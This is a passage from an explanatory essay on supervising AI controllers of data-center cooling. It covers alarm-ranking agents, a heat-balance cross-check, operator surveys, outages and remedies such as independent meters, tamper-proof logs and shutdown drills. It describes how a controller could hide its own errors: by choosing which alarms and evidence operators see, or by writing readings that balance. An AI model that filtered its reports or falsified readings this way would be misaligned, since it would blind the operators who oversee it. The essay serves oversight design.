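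The controller can also come to rely on a faulty sensor, as BCOOLER did when it learned the 2°F gap between two sensors. An alarm that reads the same sensor will then not go off. A controller that cuts power to low-priority jobs could also slow the monitoring if the logging service is in a low tier, so operators would get older readings just when the cluster was short of power.

AI summaries add another filter on what operators see. If a site produces 400 alarms overnight and an agent reports the five it ranks highest, an operator who reads only the summary can't tell whether the sixth mattered. If the same agent also chose the actions that caused the alarms, a mistake in its picture of the plant will affect both the actions and the summary. NVIDIA's operations agent shows evidence with its answers, which helps, but the agent still selects that evidence. People can also read the reasoning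 that a language-model agent writes out, but this is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

### A cross-check from physics

Operators can test some reports without understanding the controller at all. The cooling water has to carry away the servers' heat, which nearly equals the electricity they use. Rearranging the earlier formula for the coolant's temperature rise gives that heat, Q:

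Q = ṁ·c·ΔT

where ṁ is the mass of water flowing each second, c is its specific heat (about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT is how much it warms. Water flowing at 100 liters a second has a mass of about 100 kilograms a second. If it warms by 10°C, it carries 100 × 4.19 × 10 = 4,190 kilowatts, which should match the metered power of the servers.

Suppose the dashboard shows a rise of only 8°C. That implies about 3,350 kilowatts, which leaves 840 kilowatts of heat unaccounted for. Either an instrument is wrong, the report is wrong, or some heat is leaving by another route, such as a separate air-cooling system.

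The check catches some faults and misses others. In each row below, the servers really draw 4,190 kilowatts and the water really warms from 30 to 40°C:

| Fault | Reported flow | Reported temperatures | Implied heat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 L/s | 30°C in, 40°C out | 4,190 kW | Matches |
| Outlet sensor reads 2°C low | 100 L/s | 30°C in, 38°C out | 3,350 kW | Caught |
| Both sensors read 2°C low | 100 L/s | 28°C in, 38°C out | 4,190 kW | Missed |
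| Outlet sensor reads 2°C low and flow meter reads 25% high | 125 L/s | 30°C in, 38°C out | 4,190 kW | Missed |

The most worrying case is when both sensors read 2°C low, because the servers are getting warmer water than anyone thinks and the totals still agree. Because the check compares totals, it can also miss a blocked pipe that overheats a single rack. It also can't detect a poor decision that hasn't yet affected the heat flow, such as switching off a standby pump.

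Small sensor errors limit the precision of the heat measurement. If each temperature sensor can be off by 0.2°C, the measured rise can be off by 0.4°C, which changes the calculated heat by about 170 kilowatts. The water also stores heat. A loop holding 60,000 liters absorbs about 420 kilowatts while it warms by 0.1°C a minute, so operators should compare averages over a steady period rather than single readings during a load change.

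The instruments must also be independent. If every reading froze at once, as FirstEnergy's charts did, the old values would still balance. A program that could write all the readings could also make them balance. The check is therefore much stronger if the power reading comes from a meter the controller can't reach.

### Operators' judgment

Even accurate readings aren't enough for an operator to judge whether an unfamiliar action is a good one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalls testing Google's early system at a data center in Iowa. He had helped design the plant, but he and the operators concluded from the AI's recommendations that it had "learned the wrong thing". They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use dropped.

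The person recalling this now sells such controllers, but the account is plausible, and it shows how hard it was to judge the actions in advance. Gao says that caution and fixed rules have kept plants to a tiny fraction of their possible settings, and that the savings come from using the others. The controller therefore helps most where operators have the least experience. In Iowa, energy meter readings soon showed whether the actions saved energy. They couldn't have shown whether the new settings left less time to respond to a pump failure, so repeated successes like this are better evidence about efficiency than about safety.

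Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why human supervision of automated systems is likely to get worse. Automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, but they lose the skills to handle them because they no longer do the routine work. People are also poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, or works faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. BCOOLER compares about 100,000 candidate actions at each step, so a supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The first people to supervise a learned controller usually know how to run the plant without it, but their successors may never have done so.

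Operators seem cautious about giving AI control. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, the Uptime Institute's annual survey, asked 613 data center owners and operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI system to make:

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data or ranking alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
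| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the uses listed | 6% | 9% |

The question didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as operators gain experience with specialist tools. Still, in the most trusted use, AI ranks sensor alarms before people see them. If the same system also controls the cooling, its mistakes in ranking alarms could hide its mistakes in running the plant, even though ranking alarms seems low-risk because it moves no equipment.

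On average, more than 90% of respondents were very or mostly confident in the data from their sensors, software and equipment. In a separate Uptime Institute (2026) survey of 458 vendors and engineering firms, three-quarters said that poor data makes at least some of their customers hesitate to deploy AI. Both results can be true, because a vendor with only a few hesitant customers would still answer yes, but operators' confidence is no substitute for testing the instruments.

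### Remedies and their costs

A basic heat-balance check needs only a flow meter, two temperature sensors and a power meter for each hall. To keep them out-of-band, the owner would give them their own batteries and a separate network leading to a screen outside the hall. The utility's meter also checks the whole site's use of grid power. The owner would have to buy the equipment, calibrate it regularly and secure another network. The instruments also have to measure something useful. A few of FirstEnergy's charts had a direct analog feed and kept working all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which didn't help the operators much.

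An outage in July 2026 shows why the location of such equipment matters. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked a chiller controller offline at a Dutch data center run by another company, and the water pumps failed to restart. The hall reached 44°C about two hours later. One storage service's monitoring sent a high-temperature alert after eight minutes, but Google says its engineers were alerted to the hall's temperature 80 minutes after the fault. Engineers normally use console servers to reach other machines remotely, but a technician had to go to the site to recover these servers and arrived more than six hours after the fault. The facility's staff have since put the chiller controllers on a portable UPS.

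The monitoring system needs its own monitor. A simple device could send a test alarm every few minutes and, if the alarm didn't arrive, call the operators by a separate route. This would have exposed FirstEnergy's silent failure within minutes, though it would also cause an occasional false call.

Logs are more trustworthy if the controller can't write to them. The BMS can record each command as it arrives, and the sensors can report directly to the log, so neither record depends on what the controller reports. Storage is cheap. Phaidra's system reads about 10,000 values a minute, according to Gao, which at 16 bytes each comes to roughly 84 gigabytes a year. Yet Gao says that many customers keep their data for only 90 days to a year. The clocks also have to agree. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organization that oversees the North American grid's reliability, reports that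 investigators labored over thousands of items to put events in order, and it recommends recorders synchronized by GPS. Staff time is a larger burden than storage, because people have to read the logs regularly for them to be of use before an accident.

Each AI system should have its own identity in the control system, separate from any employee's account. Investigators could then tell its commands from an operator's, and staff could revoke its access without locking anyone else out. Older control systems may need upgrades to support this. A separate identity won't show when a person acted on the AI's advice, so the control system's log should also include the AI's recommendations.

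Regular manual operation keeps staff in practice and exercises the fallback. CISA advises owners to keep the ability to return to manual control, but that requires enough people who know how to use it. In the Dutch outage, staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual mode. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* describes a worse case, in which a voltage dip stopped all five running chillers in a Microsoft hall and only one of the two spares came on. The night team, which could be as few as three people, was too small to restart the chillers in time, and the emergency procedure was slow. Microsoft temporarily raised the team to seven.

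Running without the learned controller one day in 14 would lose about 7% of its energy savings, so a 10% saving would become 9.3%. Staffing is the bigger problem. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% in 2025. Days under the fixed rules also test the rules more than they give staff practice. Staff also need some time controlling the equipment by hand, or in a simulator for failures that are too dangerous to stage.

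Shutdown drills test whether staff can stop an AI system and confirm that it has stopped. A useful drill would turn off the usual dashboard and make staff rely on the independent meters, since a drop in the power reaching a rack is better evidence that a job has ended than a status message is. But NERC warns that thorough tests of a live power system risk disturbing it or interrupting service to customers, and the same is true of a data center. Operators can start with a hall that isn't yet in service, then test one row at a time. After the July outage, Google planned joint monthly emergency drills for its storage engineers and the data center team.

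Human approval works best for rare decisions. Google's early system emailed its recommendations, and Gao says operators grew tired of checking for them about every 15 minutes. Changes to safety limits, alarm thresholds, logs and protective equipment should be much rarer, so a person can examine each one. The reviewer should see the independent readings as well as the AI's explanation, or approval may become a formality. Waiting for approval can prolong a problem caused by a badly set limit, but the site can return to its fixed rules while someone reviews the change.
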